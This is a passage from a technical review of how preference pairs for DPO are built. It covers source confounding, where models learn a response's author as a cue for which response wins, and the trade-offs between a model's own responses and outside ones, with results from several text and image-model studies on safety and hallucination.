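Always choosing Gemma's response worked less well than using the reward model to choose, and it left the model worse on Arena-Hard than before training. The trained model also picked up features of Gemma's style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others were marks for bold type and bullet points. Several of these tokens were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

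In a second case, Huang and Goyal trained the same Llama model on school mathematics problems, always using human solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. Its accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the trained model also produced more digits, in repetitive and nonsensical calculations.

In the less extreme data in the fourth row of the table, mixing two sources did no visible harm, provided the reward model judged each pair. The pairs from a single model were the best and worst of five responses, which gives them an advantage over pairs made from one response each. When the researchers also selected the Gemma and Mistral pairs for the widest gap in reward, the results were slightly better than with either model alone. Llama's own responses still did much better, but that may be because Llama assigned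 them high probability, which is a separate issue from whether authorship predicts the winner.

For images, the best evidence concerns textual cues in general, not authorship specifically. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three image data sets: VLFeedback (AI judgments), POVID (inserted errors) and RLHF-V (human corrections). The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data set they were trained on. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so a reward model can evidently predict most of these choices from the wording alone.

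The cues didn't carry over to other data. Reward models trained with images averaged only 68.1% accuracy on data sets they hadn't trained on. Their accuracy was 39.5 points lower on pairs that a text-only reward model got wrong than on pairs the text-only model got right. Part of this gap may be because some of those pairs were harder. In POVID, GPT-4V tended to add descriptive details unrelated to the question when it inserted errors, so the reward models learned to treat such details as a sign of a bad response, which is close to recognizing the response's author.

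### *More is Less*: the same benchmarks, much worse safety

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared ways of building pairs for six text-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then applied DPO with 10,000 prompts. The prompts were the same for every method, but the responses and the way of choosing between them changed:

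- The model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
- GPT-4o's response was always chosen and the model's own always rejected. Two variants replaced GPT-4o's response with one from a larger open model or with a response that people had preferred in an existing data set.
- A reward model picked the best and worst from a pool of responses by six or eleven models.
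- The original data set supplied both responses, along with the human choice between them.

With general prompts, each model's average score over five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness varied by at most 0.02 between methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages don't show the improvement in general performance that the abstract attributes to using data from several models. Some scores on individual benchmarks varied more. One Mistral model scored 0.37 on a knowledge test after training with GPT-4o's responses and 0.43 after training with its own, but on the truthfulness test it scored 0.50 with GPT-4o's responses and 0.39 with its own.

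With safety prompts, the method mattered a great deal. The team gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses for harm. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the worst rating.

| Model | GPT-4o always chosen | Pool of eleven models, reward model's choice | Existing pairs, human choice | Own responses, reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
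| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 41 | 29 |
| Average | 54 | 22 | 26 | 14 |

The other two automatic methods did about as badly as the one with GPT-4o, averaging 55% and 57%. Results on a second set of safety prompts were similar overall.

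The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps of training with GPT-4o's responses, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high with the model's own. The team also trained a linear classifier to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap, but the two groups overlapped much more when the model had written both. Across all six models and all the methods, safety was best when the classifier was moderately successful. When the classifier could barely separate them, the chosen and rejected responses may have been too similar to teach much.

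This is what the worked example predicts for an outside model that always wins. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, separating chosen from rejected responses was the same task as recognizing GPT-4o. The classifier therefore shows that the models could have learned this shortcut, and the loss curve suggests that they did.

The team tried to find the feature responsible, using the pairs with human-preferred responses. The rate of harmful responses was 51% before any changes. It was 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance. These results fit the finding by Sun and colleagues that authors remain recognizable under limits on length and format, but they would also make sense if style weren't the main cause.

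### How far this evidence goes

Wrong labels could explain part of the damage. The six models had already trained on safety examples, so some of their responses to harmful requests were presumably good refusals. The automatic rule marked those as rejected whenever GPT-4o had also answered, which would teach a model to avoid refusing in its own words. A human annotator or a reward model could have ranked the model's refusal higher.

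The averages support this distinction. All three methods that always chose the outside response averaged above 50%, while every method that involved a real choice averaged below 30%, even when many models supplied the responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's response and the model's own. This version would be the closest match to M2-omni's pairing with GPT-4o, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

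The same table doesn't include the models before preference training, so it is unclear whether the automatic pairs made them less safe or just failed to make them safer. The advantage of a model's own responses also depends on the measure. When the team counted responses without a standard refusal phrase, the pool of eleven models did best at 36%, compared with 54% for the model's own responses and 77% for the pairs with GPT-4o. The automatic method did badly on both measures.

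In a text-only experiment in *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took every chosen response from a stronger outside model and every rejected one from the model being trained. They dropped the pairs in which a reward model had scored the outside response lower, which removed most of the wrong labels. Training on the remaining pairs still did worse than training only on the model's own responses, though they don't publish the figures.

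They suggest that the method works badly because it rejects good responses from the model. That explanation doesn't fit well, since they had already dropped the pairs in which the model's response scored higher. Source confounding fits better, because dropping those pairs also removed every example in which the outside style lost. However, the comparison also changed how likely the chosen responses were under the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

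Developers still build pairs this way. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model to write supportive replies for an online mental-health forum. In some of their pairs, they automatically marked a top-voted human comment as preferred over the fine-tuned model's reply. Crowd workers later rated replies on five qualities, including empathy and safety, and the trained model averaged 4.27, compared with 2.95 for the forum's comments. These ratings are a reason to let people judge each pair, but they don't prove that the automatic labels were wrong, because the crowd workers weren't forum members and rated the model after this training.

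Kim and colleagues did that in a second round, using the ratings to choose among forum comments, replies from GPT-5-nano and replies from their own model. GPT-5-nano averaged 4.33, almost the same as their model, so neither should have won much more often than the other, but forum comments would still have lost most of their comparisons. Human choices can thus produce nearly balanced wins for one pair of sources and lopsided wins for another.

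### Taking both responses from one model

The most direct remedy is to have the model being trained write both responses. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for questions about images by having their model answer each question several times with the same settings and different random seeds. Both responses then come from the same distribution, so there is no difference in authorship to learn. For text, the classifier trained by Sun and colleagues could barely tell one model's responses apart by sampling method. It was at most 59.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

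Another model, rather than people, judged the responses. It split each one into separate claims, turned every claim into a yes-or-no question about the image and counted the claims it classified as false. The response with fewer false claims became the preferred response. The team also dropped some pairs in which the preferred response was very short, so that the average difference in length was less than one word.

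Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing the chosen responses with human-annotated ones from RLHF-V. The table shows how the trained models did on two hallucination tests.

| Chosen responses | Descriptions with an invented object | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Annotated by people | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The team says the human-annotated responses were better, yet training on them led to more than twice as many descriptions with invented objects. The team suspects that these responses introduced superficial patterns. That is plausible, but changing the author also changed the content of the chosen responses and how likely the model was to write them. Even pairs with different authors seem to have helped a lot, since LLaVA 1.5, the model the team trained, had invented objects in 54.5% of its descriptions beforehand.

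The drawback, as with any pair sampled from the model being trained, is that both responses may be wrong. Developers can sometimes get better responses by changing the instructions. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that using human-written refusals as the chosen responses to unsafe requests made a text-only model refuse too often and forget other skills. Training worked better with refusals the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse.

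Wang, Li and colleagues offer a compromise in which a stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of each response and the model being trained writes the rest. Because both responses in a pair have this mixed authorship, it doesn't separate the winner from the loser. This method gave the text-only Gemma-2-9B a win rate of 71.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 68.4% for training on its own responses and 65.8% for training on pairs written entirely by the stronger model. But the team tuned the training settings for its own method, while it took the settings for training on the model's own responses from earlier work.

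### Editing one response into the other

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) control the differences between responses more tightly. They used existing good answers about images as the chosen responses and had GPT-4o, which saw only the text, create the rejected responses by inserting an error that mattered for the question. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image." People didn't choose between the responses, but they checked a sample of 500 pairs and found that 97% met the requirements.

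The responses in the resulting 30,000 pairs differ by an average of 6 word edits and 3 tokens in length, compared with 62 edits and 15 tokens for RLAIF-V. Differences in wording mislead training only if they predict the winner, so RLAIF-V's pairs aren't necessarily worse. In RLAIF-V the chosen response is longer in 45% of pairs, which is close to balanced. In VAPR it is longer in only 21%, although the other 79% appears to include pairs of equal length.

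The trained models improved by an average of 6.5% over ten benchmarks for LLaVA 1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Fine-tuning the models on the chosen answers alone made them worse, so the gain came from the contrast with the edited versions. On NaturalBench, a test with deliberately tricky pairs of images and questions, LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 12.7 before training and 14.5 after. A version trained with RLAIF-V scored 12.9, but the two training sets also differ in their prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similar style. The smaller gains for newer models suggest that the method may add less to current ones.

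Wadhawan and colleagues also tracked how quickly their models learned to rank the training pairs. With POVID, the model soon ranked almost all of them correctly, which suggests an easy cue. Accuracy rose gradually with VAPR and stayed near 50% with SIMA, whose pairs come from a single model and include 20% exact duplicates. Matching the style of two responses helps only if they still differ in quality.

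Editing can also leave traces of the editor, as it did in POVID. If GPT-4o often changes "four" to "six", the model may learn to avoid "six". The team reduced this risk by keeping a list of common substitutions and telling GPT-4o not to reuse them.

### Balancing wins across sources

Developers who already have human choices between two models' responses can balance the number of wins for each model. If the outside model won 800 pairs and the other model won 200, they could keep all 200 and a random 200 of the 800. Authorship would then not predict which response won, and a learner that recognized only authorship could not get its loss below 0.693, the loss from guessing at even odds. Alternatively, they could keep all 1,000 pairs and give each of the 200 four times the weight.

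Balancing the wins between the two models raises the error rate when annotators make mistakes. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of their choices at random and record 800 wins for the outside model and 200 for the fine-tuned model. The outside model was then actually better in 875 pairs, and the fine-tuned model's 200 wins consist of about 112 correct choices and 88 mistakes. In a balanced set of 400 pairs, with 200 wins for each model, the error rate rises from 10% to about 23%. Developers should have someone recheck the weaker model's wins before giving them more weight.

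Wins can also be equal overall but unbalanced within categories. If the outside model wins 90% of chart questions and 10% of caption requests, the model being trained can learn to use the outside model's style for charts and the other style for captions. The wins need to balance within each kind of prompt.

None of these studies directly tests balancing by source. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a text-only reward model alongside the ordinary one and gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Average accuracy on other data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This method doesn't require knowing which cue causes the problem, but it could also give extra weight to wrong labels, since those are hard to predict from the text.

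### Checking a data set for source confounding

Anyone who builds a preference data set can measure how well authorship predicts the winner, as long as they record which model wrote each response. With two sources, the classifier always picks the model that wins more often, so its accuracy is that model's share of wins. With more sources, developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model that gives each source one score for all prompts. They should fit the scores on part of the data and test them on the rest, then repeat the test for each kind of prompt. They can then compare the accuracy with how often two annotators agree. If both are 80%, authorship predicts an annotator's choice as well as a second annotator's choice does.

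High accuracy on this check doesn't prove that training will go wrong, because the outside model may win by giving better responses. A second classifier, trained to predict which model wrote a response from its text, can show whether the model in training could tell the two sources apart. If even a good classifier does little better than chance, the imbalance is mostly harmless.

Two reward models could both rank 80% of pairs from different models correctly, one by recognizing which model wrote each response and the other by judging quality. To tell them apart, developers can test each reward model separately on pairs where the weaker model's response won and on pairs where the same model wrote both responses.

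| Test pairs | Recognizes only authorship | Judges quality |
|---|---|---|
| All mixed pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed pairs the outside model won | 100% | 80% |
| Mixed pairs the fine-tuned model won | 0% | 80% |
| Both responses from the same model | 50% | 80% |

Unlike overall accuracy, the other three rows distinguish the two reward models. The same test works for a model trained with DPO, with the margin showing which response it favours. For multimodal data, developers should also run the test without the images. If accuracy barely changes on questions that require seeing the images, the model is relying on the text alone.

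## Learning from responses the model would not have written itself

Balancing the wins between two sources stops authorship from predicting the winner, but it doesn't make an outside model's responses easier to learn from. The fine-tuned model may assign those responses such low probability that training on them barely changes its outputs.

Suppose a fine-tuned model and an outside model each describe a photograph of two dogs in 100 tokens. The fine-tuned model's description begins with "There are", and the outside model's begins with "A pair of". The fine-tuned model assigns a log-probability of −50 nats to its own description and −150 to the other, which averages about 61% per token for its own and 22% for the outside model's. Over 100 tokens, this modest per-token difference makes the outside description e^100 times less likely under the fine-tuned model.

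### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why DPO often does little to reduce hallucination in models that read images. They call a response on-policy if the fine-tuned model gives it a probability above some small threshold, whoever wrote it. By this definition, training can make an outside response on-policy.

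Their first argument concerns DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is β times this divergence:

divergence = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so it is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a response that the reference policy gives zero probability. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never teach a model such a response.

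But language models never give a response zero probability, so the penalty is always finite. If the trained model wrote the outside description 10% of the time, this would add 0.1 × (150 − 2.3), or about 14.8 nats, to the divergence. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.5 units of reward, roughly the reward gap between two responses when annotators prefer one 80% of the time.

Whether the reward can overcome the penalty is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose annotators would prefer the outside description to the model's own 99% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6. With β = 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the outside description against the model's own by e^46, which raises the log-odds by 46 nats. The outside description started 100 nats behind, so it is still 54 nats behind and the model will almost never write it. With β = 0.02,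 the same preference raises the log-odds by 230 nats, which puts the outside description 130 nats ahead.

Developers rarely need the model to reproduce the outside description word for word, though. If training on "A pair of dogs" makes the model more likely to write "There are two dogs", the training has worked, even if the model is still very unlikely to write the outside description. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over in this way.

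### The shrinking update weight

The second argument is about DPO's update weight, σ(−margin), which shrinks as the chosen response gains log-probability relative to the rejected one. Yang and colleagues argue that an unlikely chosen response gains log-probability so quickly that the weight approaches zero while the model is still very unlikely to generate that response.

Unlikely words gain log-probability faster. When training raises a word's score, its log-probability rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so a word at 1% gains about ten times as fast as one at 90%. The table tracks the outside description with β = 0.1, assuming that the probability of the model's own description, the rejected one, doesn't change.

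| Gain of the chosen response | Margin | Update weight | Still behind the model's own response by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0.50 | 100 nats |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.27 | 90 nats |
| 30 nats | 3 | 0.047 | 70 nats |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.007 | 50 nats |
| 100 nats | 10 | 0.00005 | 0 nats |

The weight depends on how much the relative likelihood of the two responses has changed, not on its current value. After a gain of 50 nats, this pair has almost no further influence, although the outside description is still e^50 times less likely than the model's own. The same weighting applies to a pair of the model's own responses, but the chosen response starts out about as likely as the rejected one.

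Yang and colleagues suggest that a single update is enough to make the weight collapse, which seems too strong. They measured 200 heavily corrected responses and found that ordinary DPO left the average log-probability per token almost unchanged. A gain of 50 nats on a chosen response of a hundred tokens would be half a nat per token, which should have been easy to see. The log-probability of the rejected responses may have fallen instead, or the training may have been too gentle. The DPO stage used a learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of the rate in the supervised stage that did shift these responses. The team doesn't report the update weights, so its measurements are better evidence that DPO barely changed these responses than that a collapsing weight was the reason.

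Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because the model writes the responses it learns from. But the reward model must then judge responses unlike those it was trained on. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a text-only reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others. It agreed with human annotators only 56% of the time on pairs of responses written by their own model.

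### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, OPA-DPO, adds a fine-tuning step before preference training. The model being trained first answers 4,800 image prompts. GPT-4V, rather than human annotators, compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, scores every sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The team then fine-tunes the model on the corrected and reference answers. Finally, it runs DPO with those answers as chosen and the model's original answers as rejected, using the fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

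The extra fine-tuning step makes the chosen responses more likely before DPO begins, although the update weight still shrinks during DPO. In the example, fine-tuning might cut the outside description's deficit from 100 nats to 20, which DPO can make up before the weight vanishes. M2-omni's added instruction-tuning loss doesn't have this effect, because it trains on other examples and leaves GPT-4o's responses about as unlikely as before.

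The team also changed the DPO loss. One added term trains the model to give the right answer a higher probability when the image is intact than when 30% of its pixels are masked. Another discourages drops in the probability of the chosen responses. Without the image term, the 7-billion-parameter model fell into repetition in 15.7% of its descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

The table shows results for two sizes of LLaVA 1.5. AMBER and Object HalBench are tests in which a model describes images. Coverage is the share of an image's listed objects that the description mentions.

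| Model and training | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| 7B, DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B, fine-tuning then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| 13B, before | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 13B, fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
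| 13B, DPO only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| 13B, fine-tuning then DPO | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

The results with DPO alone show that models can learn from outside corrections, but fine-tuning first roughly halved the remaining hallucinations. Coverage also fell, and a model can hallucinate less by mentioning less. However, the 7B model covered almost exactly as much with the fine-tuning step as without it, so shorter descriptions don't explain the difference between the two methods. The extra training might explain it, because the team didn't compare OPA-DPO with a longer or stronger run of DPO alone.

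The 7B model also became more cautious on a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, answering "yes" less often. Its "yes" answers were right 95.6% of the time, up from 89.1%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

Developers still use this order of training. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026), a project on describing lecture slides aloud for blind students, fine-tuned small models on descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ran DPO on pairs of descriptions from outside models, including those three. The fine-tuned models had therefore already been trained to write much like the responses in the pairs. An AI judge or a fixed rule labelled the training pairs, and four blind and low-vision people judged a separate set for evaluation.

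### Hallucinated words that stay most likely

In December 2025, Yu, Xu and colleagues looked at the same problem one word at a time in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. In one of their examples, the correct next word is "2", but the model assigns a higher probability to a hallucinated word. The hallucinated word was still the most likely after off-policy training, while on-policy training made "2" much more likely. They also show mathematically that an off-policy update doesn't reduce the hallucinated word's lead over correct words that are absent from the training example.

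This depends on which word the training acts on, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that after "There are", the model gives "three" a probability of 60%, the correct word "two" 20%, "seven" 5% and some other word 15%. Each row of the table shows the probabilities after one training step from this starting point. All the steps are the same size, and the calculation assumes that the words' scores can change independently.

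| Training step | "Three" | "Two" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Lower "seven" | 71% | 16% |
| Lower "three" | 46% | 28% |
| Raise "two" | 35% | 47% |

Lowering the probability of "seven" makes the hallucination worse, because most of the freed probability goes to "three", which the model already favored. This can happen when an outside model wrote the rejected response and made a mistake that the model in training wouldn't make. If annotators instead reject the model's own description, training lowers the probability of "three" directly. An outside model can write the chosen response without causing this problem.

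However, the outside description never contains the words "There are", which is how the model will begin when it writes its own. Training on "A pair of dogs" makes "pair" more likely after "A", but it doesn't directly train the model on what should follow "There are". An on-policy chosen response, which the model wrote itself, is more likely to contain the correct word at the point where the model tends to go wrong.

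Yu and colleagues tested this on the 7B version of LLaVA 1.5, using an AI classifier to label responses as hallucinated or not. In the first of two training rounds, the chosen responses were existing reference answers. In the second, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and the classifier picked the best and worst. In a comparison run, they kept the second-round pairs but replaced the chosen responses with reference answers.

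| Training | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | Responses with a hallucination, MMHal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 61% |
| First round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers chosen | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, own responses chosen | 13.7% | 34% |

Training on the model's own responses did better on both tests. But training on reference answers in the second round still halved the share of descriptions with invented objects, so off-policy training can reduce existing hallucinations. In one run the reference answer won every pair. Because of this source confounding, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from how unlikely the model was to write those answers.

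The team kept the off-policy first round because it made the model's answers longer, which the model's own short answers presumably could not have done. It also dropped every prompt on which all five responses, or none, contained a hallucination. Keeping those prompts nearly doubled the data but raised the two rates to 19.0% and 65%, so the model's own responses helped only when at least one of them was good.

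### Mixing own and outside responses

Three text-only studies compare a model's own responses with outside ones more broadly. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs drawn from four of its own responses and four from outside models. An AI judge scored every response from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept the number of pairs and the spread of score differences the same across the comparisons. Pairs that combined one of the model's own responses with an outside response worked best, beating pairs of outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs of own responses by 2.56, averaged over the benchmarks.

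They then changed which source's response was preferred, while keeping one response from the model itself and one from outside in every pair. The table shows average scores on three of the benchmarks. The first row uses the starting model's published scores.

| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 29.39 |
| Own response always chosen | 23.37 |
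| Outside response always chosen | 15.88 |

This experiment partly separates the two problems. In the last two rows, authorship predicts the winner perfectly, and both scores are well below the one for ordinary mixed pairs, which is consistent with source confounding. But the model scored another 7.5 points lower when the outside response was the chosen one, which confounding alone doesn't explain. The reason may be that unlikely responses are difficult to learn from or, as He and colleagues propose, that training suppressed the model's own way of writing without giving it a usable replacement.

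*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that the better source depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on pairs of its own responses or pairs from outside models, with a reward model choosing the winners. Training on its own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics questions and 7.0 points higher on coding. Training on outside responses gave a win rate 2.9 points higher in creative writing and 3.3 points higher in personal recommendations. An AI judge decided the wins, and each category is only part of one benchmark, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

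Over the whole benchmark, training on the model's own responses gave a win rate of 27.3%, and training on outside responses gave 27.9%. Taking half the pairs from each data set gave 29.4%. The benefit didn't come from variety alone. Sampling more randomly from the model, or asking it for different answers, produced more varied but worse responses, and training on those gave win rates of 21% to 27%.

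Li and Khashabi also tried several ways to select the outside pairs, including by how likely the model was to generate them. Selecting by the reward model's estimate of quality worked better at all but one of the data sizes they tested, though likelihood may still matter.

Kutalev and Markoff got good results from selecting likely responses. For each type of task, they measured the perplexity of their own 7-billion-parameter model's responses (e raised to the average negative log-probability per token). They set a limit that 95% of those responses met, and kept an outside pair only if both of its responses also met the limit.

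| Training data | Number of pairs | Wins against the original model | Types of task that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside responses | About 200,000 | 57% | Several |
| Outside responses below the limit | About 380,000 | 64% | 2 of 10 |
| Own responses, judged by people | About 11,000 | 64% | None |

The filtered data also included pairs from another public data set, and the training settings differed, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. In the last row, training on human choices between the model's own responses matched training on a data set about 35 times as large. The team kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, which gave the smaller set an additional advantage.

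### When the quality of the chosen response matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* provides most of the evidence for using strong outside responses. In its text-only experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. When the best response was always the chosen one, the win rate on AlpacaEval stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever response was rejected. When the worst response was always the rejected one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved. The starting model had scored 12.7%, so training on pairs written by outside models improved it considerably.

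The paper also examines a design in which the chosen response is always a fixed, high-quality one and the model keeps writing new responses to reject. DPO then becomes almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. At the start of training, every pair has a weight near one half. Because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, the updates against the model's randomly sampled responses average out to zero, leaving mainly the updates towards the chosen responses.

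In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, and plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 35.8%. That seems to conflict with AIR, where always choosing the outside response left the same starting model slightly worse than before. This may be because the AIR pairs used stored responses that a judge had picked for their low scores. DPO can keep lowering the probability of those particular responses, and the effects no longer average out. The quality of the chosen responses may also have differed, and neither team tested this explanation.

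Including some of the model's own responses still helped. Replacing 10% of the pairs with ones whose rejected response came from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

### Human-ranked outside responses against the model's own

For multimodal models, the main evidence in favour of outside responses comes from *MM-RLHF*, where training a 7B model on human-ranked responses from larger models worked better than training it on its own responses ranked by reward models. *MM-RLHF* concludes that small multimodal models can't yet improve broadly by learning from their own responses. It attributes this to the model's repeated mistakes and to reward models trained mostly on conversations and natural photographs.

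The source of the responses and the judge changed together, so two of the four possible combinations are missing.

| | Ranked by people | Ranked by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Outside models' responses | Tested | Not reported |
| The model's own responses | Not reported | Tested |

Having people rank the model's own responses would show how much the source of the responses mattered. If those pairs worked nearly as well as the outside ones, the reward models' rankings were the problem. Using the same reward models to rank the outside responses would show how much the rankings mattered. The team found that better reward models helped slightly, which suggests that the rankings were part of the problem.

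### Why the results differ

Results vary widely with what a study measures. The *MM-RLHF* training pairs, all built on outside responses, more than doubled the 7B model's win rate in conversation, but the share of its image descriptions with invented objects fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. On a similar test, OPA-DPO and the second-round training by Yu and colleagues cut that share by about three quarters, though they started from an older, weaker model. Training on outside responses seems to work well for improving how a model presents an answer, but removing a specific false claim may require pairs that contain that claim.

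A model's own responses also need to include some good ones. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a right answer. At 2%, the chance falls to 15%, or less if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. This may be why a model's own responses helped with mathematics in Li and Khashabi's experiments but not with the hard multiple-choice questions in *MM-RLHF*. Whether the model could solve the problems at all probably mattered more than the subject.

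The gap between the two responses also matters. In AIR, pairs with a score difference of 2 or 3 did 1.3 points better than pairs with a difference of 1, and 5.4 points better than pairs with a difference of 4 or more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found a small benefit from wider gaps when the chosen responses stayed the same. Together, these results favour an outside model whose responses are very good but don't win every comparison by a wide margin.

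### When to pair a fine-tuned model with an outside one

Developers can start by sampling several responses per prompt from their fine-tuned model and having people check whether any are good. If some are, pairs of the model's own responses are the best choice for reducing hallucination, and they also avoid source confounding. If nearly all are bad, annotators would only be choosing between mistakes, so developers need better responses from another source.

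An outside model is also useful when all of the fine-tuned model's answers are too short, badly organized or dull, as M2-omni's often were. Pairing one response from each model then works, provided annotators actually choose between them and the fine-tuned model wins often enough. *More is Less* and AIR both found severe damage when the outside response always won.

Before paying annotators, developers should measure the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to the outside responses. This takes little extra computation, since DPO needs those probabilities anyway. If most of them fall within the range for the model's own responses, the model should be able to learn from the outside responses with ordinary DPO. If they fall far outside that range, developers can first fine-tune the model on a sample of good outside responses, or have the outside model correct the fine-tuned model's responses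 with as few changes as possible. Developers could also use InCo-DPO's mixed responses, which a stronger model begins and the model in training finishes, though the evidence for them is text-only.

Fine-tuning on outside answers can also teach a model to guess at details it can't see. If the print on a medicine label is too small for the model's image encoder, a better chosen response would say that the model can't read it.
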